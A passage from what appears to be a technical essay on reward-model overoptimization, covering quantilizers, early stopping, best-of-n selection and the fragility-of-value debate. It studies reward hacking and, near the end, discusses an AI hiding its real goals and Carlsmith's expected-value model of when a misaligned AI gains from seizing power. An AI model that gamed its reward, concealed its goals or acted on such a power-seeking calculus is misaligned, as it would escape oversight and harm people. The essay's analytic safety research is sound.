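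Larger proxies gave higher gold rewards, and the constants changed smoothly with proxy size. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size did little better than chance. A larger policy started with a higher gold reward and gained less, but its gold reward peaked at almost the same divergence. Adding a KL penalty had the same effect on gold reward as stopping training early.

Some methods train directly on human preferences, without a separate reward model, and they also overoptimize. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement learning formula fits these methods' win rates, as judged by GPT-4. A quadratic in d fits about equally well, so the data support a rise and fall in win rate more strongly than any particular formula.

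### How the gain depends on the amount of data

Gao and colleagues found no clear formula for the effect of the number of comparisons. Aouad and colleagues derived one from a simple model. Each possible response has an independent, normally distributed true reward with standard deviation σ, and each prompt makes a random share p of the responses suitable. The designer learns about the rewards only through M comparisons between pairs chosen in advance. For any policy within K nats of a base policy that knows nothing about the rewards, the average gain is at most

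σ · √( 2 · min{ K, log(1 + 2pM) } ).

The K part is the upper bound for normally distributed rewards under a KL limit. The other part comes from the number of comparisons. M comparisons involve at most 2M responses, of which about 2pM suit a given prompt, and they give no information about the rest. The policy therefore can't do better than pick the best of about 2pM normal draws, whose expected maximum is at most roughly σ√(2 log(2pM)).

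Aouad and colleagues also show that a designer can come within a constant factor of this bound by comparing every pair among about √(2M) responses. This works even with noisy labels, though the constant then depends on the noise.

With p = 1% and 300,000 comparisons, the data limit the gain to 4.17σ. Ten times as many comparisons raise the limit to only 4.69σ, and this requires a large enough K.

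The theorem explains why gains level off but not why they reverse. The proxy in the proof is the best possible estimate of the true reward given the data, so its average score equals the average true reward under any policy, whereas a real reward model's average score can differ from the average true reward.

For the experiments, a 70-billion-parameter Nemotron reward model served as the gold standard, and the proxies had 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. Aouad and colleagues trained them on 600 to 300,000 comparisons and tested them on 128 new prompts with 8,192 answers each. For each proxy they recorded the highest gold reward over all values of n, then fitted a + b·f(M) with several functions f. For the smallest proxy and noiseless labels, the fits were:

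| Function f(M) | Share of variation explained (R²) |
|---|---|
| √log M | 0.992 |
| log M | 0.990 |
| √M | 0.803 |
| M | 0.571 |

R² for √log M ranged from 0.947 to 0.992 across proxy sizes, noisy and noiseless labels, and two optimization methods. The results clearly rule out growth like √M, but they only weakly distinguish √log M from log M, because each is almost a linear function of the other over this range of M. With noisy labels, log M fitted the smallest proxy slightly better than √log M did. Because the researchers chose n at the observed peak, the fits test how the peak depends on M, not the full formula with K.

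The law assumes that rewards are normally distributed, but it also held when they weren't. For the four prompts that Aouad and colleagues examined, the gold scores were skewed towards low values.

### How light tails and overoptimization can both occur

Overoptimization can still occur with light-tailed scores if the error depends on true utility. Kwa and colleagues explain the declines that Gao and colleagues measured this way, and the programming results support their explanation. For three reward models, the share of correct programs was highest at n = 1, which is a random pick. Choosing the highest-scoring of several programs therefore did worse than choosing at random, which can't happen if the error is independent of true utility.

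One of the three is a 7-billion-parameter Starling model, from the same family as the model whose scores Kwa and colleagues found to be light-tailed. They tested chatbot text rather than programs, so the two findings are about different outputs. But simulations in *Whether or Where?* show that light tails and harm can occur together. When the noise was normally distributed and largest for the worst outputs, the true value of best-of-n's picks clearly peaked and then fell in four of six cases, and in one case it ended below that of a random pick. In one of the failing cases, the proxy still ranked 83% of pairs correctly.

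If true utility declines but stays above the base policy's average, more explanations are possible. A sample of 30,000 scores reveals almost nothing about errors rarer than one in 30,000. Best-of-60,000 is likely to find some of these errors, and reinforcement learning can make even rarer outputs common. A few large errors that are independent of true utility could therefore cause the decline even if every plot of the sampled scores looks normal. A tester who has judgements of true utility can take the outputs that score highly after optimization, both good and bad, and compare their errors with those of ordinary outputs. If bad outputs already have larger errors under the base policy, the error depends on true utility. If large errors appear only after optimization, the original sample was too small to reveal them.

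## Deciding how hard to optimize

In the earlier example with one terrible outcome in 10,000, the same proxy produced a true gain of 0.41 at n = 10 and a loss of 0.13 at n = 10,000. A designer who has measured a proxy's error therefore still has to decide how far to optimize.

### Whether to optimize at all

Marklund and colleagues proved that an exact maximizer can need a proxy with an enormous amount of information about V. Their Theorem 3, which they call Goldilocks' Law, covers an agent under a KL penalty. However few bits the designer can supply, some proxy within that limit lets the agent do better than the best uninformed policy at some positive amount of optimization pressure. The theorem assumes that there are finitely many policies and outcomes, and that the best uninformed policies sometimes differ in true value, so that the agent has something to choose between.

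The proof sets the proxy U equal to ηV plus independent normal noise, with η small to keep the information low. The agent starts with equal probability on each of the best uninformed policies and reweights them by exp(λU), where λ is the optimization pressure. As λ rises from zero, the average V initially changes at a rate equal to the covariance of U and V across those policies. The noise adds nothing to this covariance, so the covariance equals η times the variance of V, which is positive.

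The theorem doesn't specify a value for λ, and it doesn't hold for every proxy. But the covariance formula works for any base policy, so a designer can use it to check whether light optimization will help. If U and V are positively correlated among ordinary outputs, a strong enough KL penalty yields a policy slightly better than the base policy, but if the correlation is negative, even the lightest optimization makes the policy worse.

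### Quantilizers

Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed the quantilizer, an agent that limits harm without information about where the proxy is wrong. It ranks the base policy's outcomes by proxy score, keeps the highest-scoring outcomes that together make up a fraction q of the probability, and picks one at random in proportion to its original probability. At q = 1 it is the base policy, and as q goes to zero it approaches exact maximization over the outcomes the base policy can produce.

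Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, proves that no outcome becomes more than 1/q times as likely. Outcomes above the cut become exactly 1/q times as likely, an outcome on the boundary gets at most that, and the rest get nothing. For any cost c(o) that is never negative, the quantilizer's expected cost is therefore

E_Q[c] = Σ Q(o) · c(o) ≤ Σ (π₀(o)/q) · c(o) = E_π₀[c] / q.

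With q = 0.01, expected harm is at most 100 times the base level. If the base policy causes an average of one accident per million actions, the quantilizer causes at most one per 10,000. This bound holds for any kind of harm, however heavy the tail of the error. Drawing 1,000 samples and picking at random from the ten with the highest scores gives the same guarantee.

Best-of-100 also makes no outcome more than 100 times as likely, but it raises the average proxy score less than the quantilizer does. With normally distributed scores, the increases are 2.51 and 2.67 standard deviations, respectively. MIRI's *New paper* (2015), which announced Taylor's work, reports that quantilizers are optimal among policies with the same limit on costs. The quantilizer here makes the highest-scoring outcomes the full 100 times as likely.

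The bound is the base policy's risk multiplied by 1/q, so it is useful only if that risk is tiny. With q = 0.01, if the base policy causes a disaster once in 1,000 actions, the bound is 10%. If it causes a disaster once in 100 actions, the bound is 100%, which is no limit. The quantilizer's risk does reach 100% if the disastrous actions are the ones with the highest proxy scores, because it then chooses only those actions.

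MIRI also warns that quantilizers do badly in repeated games. Suppose a disaster happens only if the agent takes a certain action three times in a row, and the base policy takes this action 1% of the time. The base risk is one in a million. If the action has the highest proxy score, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 takes it every time and the disaster is certain. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* extends the method to sequential decisions by assuming that costs are independent in a way that rules out such combinations, and gives a polynomial-time algorithm for finding the policy.

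To choose q, a designer needs to weigh the harm against the gain. Suppose the proxy never underestimates true utility and overestimates it by k on average under the base policy. The error is then a cost that is never negative, so

E_Q[V] ≥ E_Q[U] − k/q.

The table uses k = 0.01 and normally distributed proxy scores with mean 0 and standard deviation 1.

| Share kept q | Average proxy score | k/q | Average V, at least |
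|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.75 | 0.10 | 1.65 |
| 2.5% | 2.34 | 0.40 | 1.94 |
| 1% | 2.67 | 1.00 | 1.67 |
| 0.1% | 3.37 | 10.00 | −6.63 |

The guarantee is highest near q = 2.5%. If k were ten times smaller, the designer could safely select harder.

If the proxy can also underestimate, a small average error is weaker evidence, because underestimates of some outcomes can cancel out overestimates of others. Carey proved that when errors have no limit in either direction and the designer knows only their average, only the base policy has any guarantee. A tester can avoid this problem by averaging the errors' absolute values, since the 1/q bound applies to those directly.

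Carey tested quantilizers that imitated only the highest-scoring human demonstrations in three simulated tasks. The quantilizers earned more true reward than the optimizer in all three. In the walking task, the proxy rewarded a robot for leaning forward, and the optimized robot leaned until it fell over. Compared with plain imitation of all the demonstrations, the quantilizer with q = 0.01 did much better on the walking task, but quantilizers did somewhat worse on the other two. One of those was a pinball game, the only task in which the theory gave a guarantee.

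### Early stopping

An agent that improves its policy in steps can stop partway. Karwowski and colleagues derived a rule for when to stop by treating policies as points in a polytope and rewards as directions. To use the rule, the designer needs an upper bound θ on the angle between the proxy and the true reward.

If the proxy has length 1, a step at an angle φ from its direction raises the proxy by cos φ per unit of distance. In the worst case, the true reward lies an angle θ beyond the proxy, and so φ + θ from the step. The true value then falls if φ + θ exceeds 90°, or equivalently if cos φ < sin θ. The agent should therefore stop before the first step whose proxy gain per unit of distance is below sin θ. (The printed pseudocode has this inequality reversed.) Since that gain never increases along the path of steepest ascent, the stopping point also has the highest worst-case true value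 of any point on the path.

With θ = 30°, the agent stops when a step would yield less than half the proxy gain of a step straight along the proxy. Suppose it reaches a face of the polytope where the next step is at 70° from the proxy. The proxy gain per unit of distance is cos 70°, about 0.34, so the agent stops. Per unit of distance, the step would have lost 0.17 of true value if the true reward is 30° from the proxy on the side away from the step, or gained 0.77 if it is 30° from the proxy on the same side as the step.

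Following the rule means giving up that possible gain to avoid the possible loss. In the simulations described earlier, the rule prevented every fall in true reward but lost 10% to 44% of the reward on average, depending on the type and size of the environment. The loss was smaller when the proxy was close to the true reward. Without the rule, true reward would have fallen in only about a fifth of the runs.

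A θ that is too large only makes the agent stop too soon, but if θ is too small, true reward can fall as much as it would with no stopping rule. Karwowski and colleagues suggest estimating θ from expert judgements of true reward, or from the learning method and the amount of training data. The exact rule is impractical in large environments because the number of deterministic policies grows exponentially with the number of states. Their experiments used approximations to steepest ascent.

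### Choosing n

A designer using best-of-n must decide how many samples to draw. Khalaf and colleagues (2025) identified several shapes that the curve of true utility can take as selection gets stronger. Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, lists them as steady improvement, a rise followed by a fall, an immediate fall, and a fall followed by improvement. Khalaf and colleagues also proposed a tuning method, HedgeTune, in their study of single-peaked curves.

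*Whether or Where?* explains the shapes through Q(u), the average true utility of outputs at quantile u of the proxy score. The gain from one more draw is

V(n + 1) − V(n) = ∫₀¹ uⁿ(1 − u) dQ(u).

An extra draw matters only if it beats the current best. For each level u, the first n draws all fall below u with probability uⁿ, and the new draw lands above it with probability 1 − u. The product of these probabilities is largest at u = n/(n + 1), so the effect of going from 100 to 101 draws depends mainly on whether Q is rising or falling near the top 1% of scores.

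If Q has a single peak, the designer can stop at the first n where another draw brings no gain, and no larger n will do better. This rule fails for the fourth shape. For the earlier proxy that ranks the top tenth of outputs correctly and reverses the rest, the average true utility is 0.50 at n = 1, falls to 0.42 at n = 3, and reaches 0.98 at n = 50. A designer following the rule would stop at n = 1, so it is worth estimating the whole curve.

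The estimate requires a pool of outputs with known true utility. In the split tests described earlier, the limits on n in *Whether or Where?* raised the share of correct answers by an average of 0.0085 compared with n = 32. The gain was 0.092 for the six combinations of task and reward model whose top-scoring answers were worse than a random pick. A softer selection rule, which doesn't always take the top-ranked answer, did about as well.

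### Pessimistic selection

Without such a pool, a designer might know only ε, the root-mean-square error under the base policy. Huang, Block and colleagues bound the loss of best-of-n by roughly C/n + √n · ε, where C is the average coverage of a good policy. This bound is smallest at n = (2C/ε)^(2/3). With C = 16 and ε = 0.01, that is about 217 draws and a bound of about 0.22, but the formula omits constants, so it is only a rough guide to n.

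Their cautious alternative penalizes average coverage. A short argument shows why this works when the selector can optimize exactly. Let C_π be the average coverage under a policy π. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the average error under π is at most √C_π · ε, so for any β above zero

E_π[V] ≥ E_π[U] − √C_π · ε ≥ E_π[U] − ½βC_π − ε²/(2β).

The second step holds because the product of two numbers is at most half the sum of their squares. A selector that maximizes E_π[U] − ½βC_π therefore maximizes a lower bound on true utility. With β = ε/√C, its loss relative to the good policy is at most 2√C · ε, or 0.08 in the example. No method can guarantee a loss below an eighth of this bound.

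In the example, β is 0.0025. If scores lie between 0 and 1, no output becomes more than about 400 times as likely, however many samples the designer draws. Extra draws only bring the selector closer to its intended policy. The designer has to estimate ε and guess C. The method also loses value when the rare outputs with the highest scores really are the best.

### A budget set by the amount of data

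Aouad and colleagues recommend setting the KL limit K in proportion to log(pM), where M is the number of comparisons used to train the proxy and p is the share of responses that suit a given prompt. They argue that a smaller limit wastes data and a larger one risks overoptimization. Their upper bound on the gain stops rising once K reaches log(1 + 2pM), which corresponds to n of about 5.4pM for best-of-n. With p = 1% and 300,000 comparisons, this point is at 8.7 nats, or about 16,000 draws.

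The proof that a designer can come close to the ceiling uses the smaller quantity log(p√(2M)), which is only 2.0 nats here, or about 20 draws. The theory therefore leaves a very wide range for n. It also doesn't prove that exceeding the limit does harm, and the experiments didn't measure how the best K depends on M. The rule is more useful for adjusting a budget than for setting one. If a designer collects ten times as much data after finding a good K, the formulas suggest adding between 1.2 and 2.3 nats.

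### From a measured error to a chosen n

The methods compare as follows:

| Method | Guarantee | What the designer must know | Value given up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantilizer | Expected harm at most 1/q times the base level | How rare harm is under the base policy | Anything better than the average of the top q |
| Early stopping | No step lowers true reward | An upper limit on the angle θ | 10% to 44% on average in simulations |
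| Tested limit on n | None outside the tested pool and prompts | True utility of many sampled outputs | Any gain from a larger n |
| Pessimistic selection | Loss at most 2√C · ε, with exact optimization | ε and a guess at C | Rare outputs that deserve their high scores |
| KL limit from data | None against loss | M and p | Little if the limit is generous |

A designer can combine them. Suppose a coding model writes n programs for each request and delivers the one that a reward model scores highest. The designer collects 400 problems with automatic tests, generates 100 programs for each, and uses half of the problems to choose n. The designer then ranks each problem's programs by score and checks how many are correct.

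| Rank by proxy score | Share correct |
|---|---|
| Lowest 50 | 30% |
| Next 40 | 50% |
| Next 9 | 65% |
| Highest | 20% |

The reward model works well except at the very top, where it favors programs that look good but fail. If n of the 100 programs are drawn at random, the best-scoring one has rank j, counted from the bottom, with probability C(j − 1, n − 1)/C(100, n), where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. Weighting the shares by these probabilities gives the curve:

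| n | 1 | 4 | 8 | 10 | 12 | 16 | 32 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share correct | 41.1% | 52.3% | 55.1% | 55.5% | 55.7% | 55.4% | 50.3% | 20.0% |

The peak is at n = 12. If the reward model was trained on 30,000 comparisons and p is 1%, the data formula would allow about 1,600 draws, far more than 12. The designer then uses the other 200 problems to check that best-of-12 still beats both a single draw and best-of-32.

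Besides being incorrect, a program could delete a user's files. The designer examines 30,000 programs from the base policy, each written for a different request, and finds none that does this. With 95% confidence, the base policy writes such programs for fewer than one in 10,000 requests. Best-of-n makes no program more than n times as likely, so to keep the rate below one in 1,000 by this bound, n must be at most 10. Lowering n from 12 to 10 reduces the share of correct programs by only 0.2 percentage points, so the designer chooses n = 10.

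Best-of-10 diverges from the base policy by at most 1.4 nats, but training the model with a KL limit of 1.4 nats would not give the designer the same guarantee. A policy within that limit could raise the share of programs that delete files from one in 10,000 to about 21%.

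## Which kind of closeness the fragility-of-value argument needs

The designer of the coding model could limit the harm by drawing fewer samples. The fragility-of-value argument concerns an agent that nobody limits and that optimizes the whole future for values slightly different from people's. Whether that future could be worthless depends on what "slightly" means.

### The 2009 argument

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, published the argument in January 2009. Cross and colleagues trace this use of "fragile" to him. He claimed that the future will contain "almost nothing of worth" unless the goals that shape it have a "detailed reliable inheritance from human morals and metamorals". Metamorals are the standards by which people revise their morals.

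His best-known example is a mind that has nearly all human values but no dislike of repetition. It finds the best possible experience and replays it forever. Another mind values the feelings of discovery and love but not the events themselves, so it produces only the feelings. A third values everything humans value except conscious experience, and makes discoveries that nobody is there to enjoy.

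Yudkowsky doesn't expect boredom to appear by itself in such a mind. An agent that maximizes expected utility explores only until it expects no further gain from searching, then repeats the best option it has found. An agent with no human values at all might fill the universe with paperclips.

According to Yudkowsky's *In Praise of Boredom*, losing any one of sympathy, boredom or consciousness would eliminate most of the future's expected value. But he adds that people might want to be friends with an alien species that had evolved just these few qualities, which suggests that many other differences from humans would be tolerable.

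The argument has roughly these premises:

1. Some powerful goal system decides how most of the available resources are used.
2. Human value has several parts that a good future can't do without.
3. A goal system that doesn't inherit human values in detail will lack at least one of those parts.
4. A powerful optimizer produces almost none of what its goals leave out.
5. Nobody corrects the goals afterwards.

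Alex Turner later pointed out that the argument needs something like the fourth premise, because a future that nobody optimizes for human values might still contain much of what people value. Turner's simplest reason to doubt this is that even a decent future takes resources, and for most goals, an agent would use those resources for something else.

These premises concern goals that lack a whole part of human value. *[SEQ RERUN] Value is Fragile*, a later forum summary, describes an AI builder who gets everything right except one thing. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith notes that people often draw the broader lesson that slightly wrong values of any kind are ruinous.

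### A missing value and a misjudged one

Katja Grace of AI Impacts questioned the broader lesson in 2019 and again in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022). There she objects that Yudkowsky's examples set a component of value to zero, so we learn little from them about small changes. Small changes seem to be the more likely errors when a system learns values from many examples.

A simple model shows how both could be right. Suppose a future has a great many moments, each holding one experience, and there are as many possible experiences as moments, with qualities spread evenly between 0 and 1. Repeating an experience has no true value, but the proxy values a repeat at a fraction s of the original. An agent that maximizes the proxy includes each experience with a quality above s once, then fills the remaining moments with repeats of the best one. The true utility per moment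 is then (1 − s²)/2, compared with 1/2 if every experience is included once, so the agent loses a share s² of the possible value.

| Proxy value of a repeat, s | Moments spent on repeats | Average V | Value lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0.500 | 0% |
| 0.1 | 10% | 0.495 | 1% |
| 0.5 | 50% | 0.375 | 25% |
| 0.9 | 90% | 0.095 | 81% |
| 1 | 100% | about 0 | nearly 100% |

An agent with no boredom loses nearly everything, as in Yudkowsky's example, while an agent whose boredom is slightly too weak loses 1%. If enough new experiences of quality at least 0.9 existed to fill the future, the agent would lose nothing until s exceeded 0.9.

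This proxy has a uniform error of s, but its error is that large only in a future made up almost entirely of repeats of the best experience. Exact repeats are rare in ordinary lives, so a test on such lives would find almost no error even at s = 1. Grace's point therefore depends on whether the training data contain enough information about repetition to keep s small. That information could come from people's opinions about an endlessly repeated future, but not from more records of ordinary days.

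Grace also argues that human values are a region rather than a single point. People may still disagree after long reflection, and one person might reach different conclusions depending on how the reflection went. If an AI's values fell within that region, the result should be no worse on average than letting other people decide the future. Incentives can also keep agents with a wider range of values in line, as they do with most ill-meaning people today, though this range is probably narrower for more capable agents. Grace notes that nobody knows how close to human values is close enough.

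The comparison with other people is reassuring only if their ideal futures are good. AI Impacts' *Argument for AI x-risk from variance in human values* describes a utilitarian and a Christian who both work to reduce poverty. Given enormous power, the utilitarian might replace humans with efficient pleasure-producing systems, while the Christian might devote most resources to glorifying God. Each might consider the other's future a radical loss. Their values are close on average over familiar choices but far apart at the extremes. As a counterargument, AI Impacts suggests that people might largely agree after enough reflection.

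### Typical faces and the most face-like image

Grace compares learning values with learning faces. Faces could be called fragile too, since a face without a nose doesn't look human. A child drawing from memory may leave out the nose, but networks trained on photographs rarely do, and a network trained on human judgements may likewise be unlikely to leave out boredom.

Nate Soares of MIRI replied that the image a network rates as most face-like doesn't look human. Defenders of the analogy answered that image generators draw samples from the range of typical faces instead of searching for that image, and that the samples look normal.

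The two observations are consistent because sampling and maximizing require different kinds of closeness. A generator that produces a strange face once in 10,000 samples has a small average error, which is good enough for sampling. An agent that searches for the highest-scoring future needs a score that doesn't greatly overestimate any future it considers. The analogy therefore supports Grace's view for an AI that imitates what good people typically do, but supports it much less for one that maximizes a learned score. This difference has already appeared with reward models on programming problems, where picking the highest-scoring program was sometimes worse than picking one at random.

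Ege Erdil, another participant, pointed out that people recognize faces almost perfectly but can misjudge a plan or a future world. A system trained on their judgements would learn to find what looks good to them, including futures they would regret.

Others objected that an AI can know what people value without caring about it. The function that guides the AI's choices must itself be close to human values, so an accurate model of those values elsewhere in its network is not enough. Grace accepts a version of this problem, in which training could produce an AI that hides its real goals until it is free to act, and those goals could be almost anything.

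### Close in people's concepts or in a machine's

In reply to Grace's 2019 doubts, the alignment researcher John Wentworth said that "close" has no fixed meaning. Two descriptions of value can be close in human concepts but far apart in a machine's representation, or the reverse. For example, changing one character in a program can turn "happiness minus suffering" into "happiness plus suffering". The two functions are close if distance is measured by the number of changed characters, but they rank many futures in opposite orders.

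Wentworth therefore asks for which measures of distance value is fragile. The relevant measure depends on the scenario. If one AI suddenly takes control, it is probably based on what that AI treats as similar. If many companies run competing AIs, it might be based on economic results, so that equally profitable outcomes count as similar.

Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, answered that machine learning seems good at learning distances. With richer data, he expected image models to have nearly the same concept of a tree as people. Wentworth agreed about trees but not about values, because nobody can state the correct distance for values or check whether a machine has learned it. Shah was predicting what would probably happen, whereas Wentworth wanted a guarantee. Similarly, an engineer designing a record-breaking bridge would want a simulation of it, not only statistics on earlier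 bridges.

Even a good match between concepts doesn't by itself limit the loss. That would take a result like the regret bound for STARC distances, and neither Shah nor Wentworth offered one for concepts. Without one, similar concepts are evidence that the error is small in familiar cases, but how large it is in extreme cases remains unknown.

### Who optimizes, and how

In a review of the debate, Turner argued that the participants were answering different questions. Fragility is how sensitive the value of the outcome is to changes in the goals of those who shape the future. It depends on which changes one considers and on what happens after them. A maximizer and a quantilizer can produce different results from the same flawed goals, and a flawed recommender system does less damage in a society that already manages such systems well.

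The last premise, that nobody corrects the goals, also depends on later events. In 2019, Grace asked whether people could correct AI systems faster than those systems gained influence. In a comment on the same post, Steve Byrnes suggested that an AI that respected people's wish for control would ask before doing anything irreversible. Its other values could then be imperfect without determining the future, but the values that make it ask and accept the answer would still need to be accurate.

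In the discussion with Turner, Wentworth sketched a way to measure sensitivity using the curvature of true utility V around its best point. A small displacement from that point loses little value in directions where V is nearly flat and much more in directions where V curves sharply, so the loss depends on which directions the agent can move the world in.

The sketch takes the displacement as given. But as with flat maxima, the same error moves the agent farther where V is flatter, so the agent can lose more value along a flat direction than along a sharply curved one. The sketch also doesn't cover a future of endless repetition, which lies far from the best point. Wentworth acknowledged that the sketch had many problems.

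Turner also mentioned two results for Markov decision processes. One is the 2ε bound per step. The other is that an agent with no idea which goal is correct can't guarantee more than half of the attainable value. To see why, suppose one of two options is worth 1 and the other 0. Choosing the first with probability p guarantees only the smaller of p and 1 − p, which is at most a half. If only one of a million options is good, the guarantee is at most a millionth.

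The first result applies to an agent that is nearly right about everything, and the second applies to one that knows nothing. An AI trained on human judgements would be somewhere in between, so neither result determines how much true value it would lose.

### Two agents with slightly different values

In 2024, Carlsmith stated the broader lesson as a claim about two agents, A and B, whose values would differ slightly even after ideal reflection. If value is fragile, intense optimization for A's values leads to a future with little value by B's standards.

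How often reflection ends in different values is a separate question. Carlsmith guesses that slightly different versions of one person would often reach the same conclusions. He also wouldn't be surprised to find other people's ideal futures very good.

The claim fails for some pairs of agents. An agent that wants at least one paperclip would be satisfied with a future shaped by an agent that wants as many as possible, though not the reverse. Someone who cares only about preventing suffering may not mind a universe of paperclips. If agent A cares even a little about agent B's values, A might set aside resources for B, which could be enough if B's needs are modest.

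Carlsmith reconstructs the theoretical argument for fragility as an argument about extremes. Two utility functions may agree over a familiar range, but extreme search goes beyond it. If, outside that range, a top score under the approximate function U carries no information about the true function V, the expected true utility is that of a random arrangement of matter, which most people would consider worthless.

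The results on tails show that when the error is independent of true utility V, a top score becomes uninformative only if the error's tail is heavy enough. V then returns to its average under the starting distribution. That average is close to nothing if the agent starts from random arrangements of matter, but it is an ordinary human result if the agent starts from what competent, well-meaning people do. The fragility-of-value argument therefore needs either independent error with a heavy enough tail and a starting distribution whose average value is close to nothing, or error that depends on V and is largest for bad outcomes.

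Carlsmith also doubts that paperclips are a fair example, because they aren't close to human values. An AI with slightly odd concepts of helpfulness and honesty might behave much like a good one until it searched far beyond familiar options.

If the relation between A and B is symmetric, an AI with slightly wrong values would also see almost no value in a future run by people. This matters most when taking power is risky. Suppose the AI values a future it controls at 1, a failed attempt to take power at 0 and a human-run future at h. It gains in expectation from an attempt if the probability of success exceeds h. At h = 0.99, it needs more than a 99% chance of success, but at h = 0.01, a 2% chance is enough. Carlsmith suggests that credible commitments to share power could raise h. If taking power is very easy, fragility hardly affects this decision, since the AI might make the attempt even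 at h = 0.99.

Dividing power among many agents doesn't obviously help B if none of them shares B's values. One might fill its part of the universe with paperclips and another with staples. But B may still keep a share of the resources, as a selfish person does today. Other people have different aims and are together far more powerful, but laws and moral norms protect individuals. The value of B's share depends on how V grows with resources. If V is proportional to resources, a 1% share gives B 1% of the possible value. If V = r/(r + 0.0001), where r is the share, a 1% share gives B 99% of it.

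### The argument under each kind of closeness

On a scale where an empty universe is worth 0 and the best reachable future is worth 1, suppose optimizing the proxy leads to a future worth at most 0.01. By the proof of the 2ε bound, the proxy's overestimate of that future and its underestimate of the best one must add up to at least 0.99. At least one of these errors must then be 0.495 or more, about half the value of the best future. A reader of Carlsmith's essay similarly argued that such failures come from poor generalization and can't occur if the approximation is good everywhere.

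| Meaning of "slightly wrong" | Can the future be worth almost nothing? | What decides it |
|---|---|---|
| Small error in every reachable future | No, if the best reachable future is worth far more than 2ε | Evidence about futures that nobody has seen |
| Small average error | Yes | How far the agent can raise the probability of rare futures |
| One attribute missing | Yes | Whether a future without it has much value, and whether it competes for resources |
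| All attributes present, trade-offs wrong | Sometimes | The worst point on the Pareto frontier, and the form of the proxy |
| Similar concepts | Possibly | Whether the distance between concepts limits the loss |
| Similar behaviour in familiar situations | Yes | Behaviour with much greater power |

Small average error allows the conclusion, as the thin-spike proxies of Cross and colleagues show, but doesn't make it likely.

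When a proxy gets the trade-offs between attributes wrong, its form can matter more than its weights. Yudkowsky's second premise suggests that value behaves somewhat like a product, which is nearly zero if any factor is missing. Suppose V = 4xy, where attributes x and y share a budget of 1. Splitting the budget equally gives the maximum, V = 1. Optimizing a proxy with the right form but unequal weights, x^0.6 · y^0.4, leads to x = 0.6 and y = 0.4, and V is still 0.96. Optimizing a proxy that adds the attributes with almost equal weights, 1.01x + y, puts the whole budget into x, and V is 0. This proxy includes both attributes, but adding them makes one a substitute for the other.

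To apply the fragility argument to a particular AI, defenders of the argument must show that the AI's learned goals rank some nearly worthless future above all the good ones, and that the AI could bring that future about. Critics need evidence that the errors in those goals stay small in unfamiliar futures, or that the AI won't move far from familiar ones. Realistic faces and good behaviour in ordinary tests don't show either of these things.

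### Small compared with what

Optimizing an approximate utility function may not protect what people value now, even if its error is small in every possible future. Suppose everything of value in today's world is worth 1 unit, and the best possible future, with vast numbers of settled star systems, is worth a trillion. A uniform error of 0.1% of the best possible future is then a billion units. The 2ε bound limits the agent's loss to two billion units, which is far more than the value of today's world.

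| Best future within the agent's reach (units) | Guaranteed value (units) | Guaranteed share |
|---|---|---|
| 1 trillion | 998 billion | 99.8% |
| 10 billion | 8 billion | 80% |
| 1 billion | none | none |
| 1 | none | none |

An agent that can reach the best possible future is guaranteed to produce one nearly as good, although the loss may be two billion times the value of today's world. An agent whose choices affect only today's world has no such guarantee. It could replace that world with something worthless, because the two differ in value by only 1 unit, which is far smaller than the error. A designer should therefore compare the error with the differences in value between the options the agent has.

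Cross and colleagues also have to choose a scale. In their finite model, 0 is the worst imaginable outcome and 1 is the best, whether or not any available state reaches either. In their continuous model, the scale runs from the worst state of the world to the best. On both scales, even a tolerance of 0.01 could cover the entire difference between today's world and an empty one.

The choice of comparison also affects what "almost nothing" means. A future with 0.1% of the best possible value would be a near-total loss compared with what was possible, but a billion times better than today's world. Such a future could fit Grace's 2019 suggestion that imperfectly aligned AI might still lead to what people would recognize as a wondrous utopia, though not the best one. A universe of paperclips would be worthless by either comparison.

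These numbers assume that value grows in proportion to the number of good lives or settled worlds. If V is instead the base-10 logarithm of 1 plus the number of units, today's world is worth 0.30 and the best possible future is worth 12. An error of 0.1% of the maximum is then 0.012, and the loss is at most 0.024, so an agent that could only preserve or destroy today's world would preserve it. The two functions rank outcomes in the same order but can rank gambles differently. A one-in-a-billion chance of the best possible future is worth a thousand times as much as today's world under the proportional function, but about 25 million times less than today's world under the logarithmic one.
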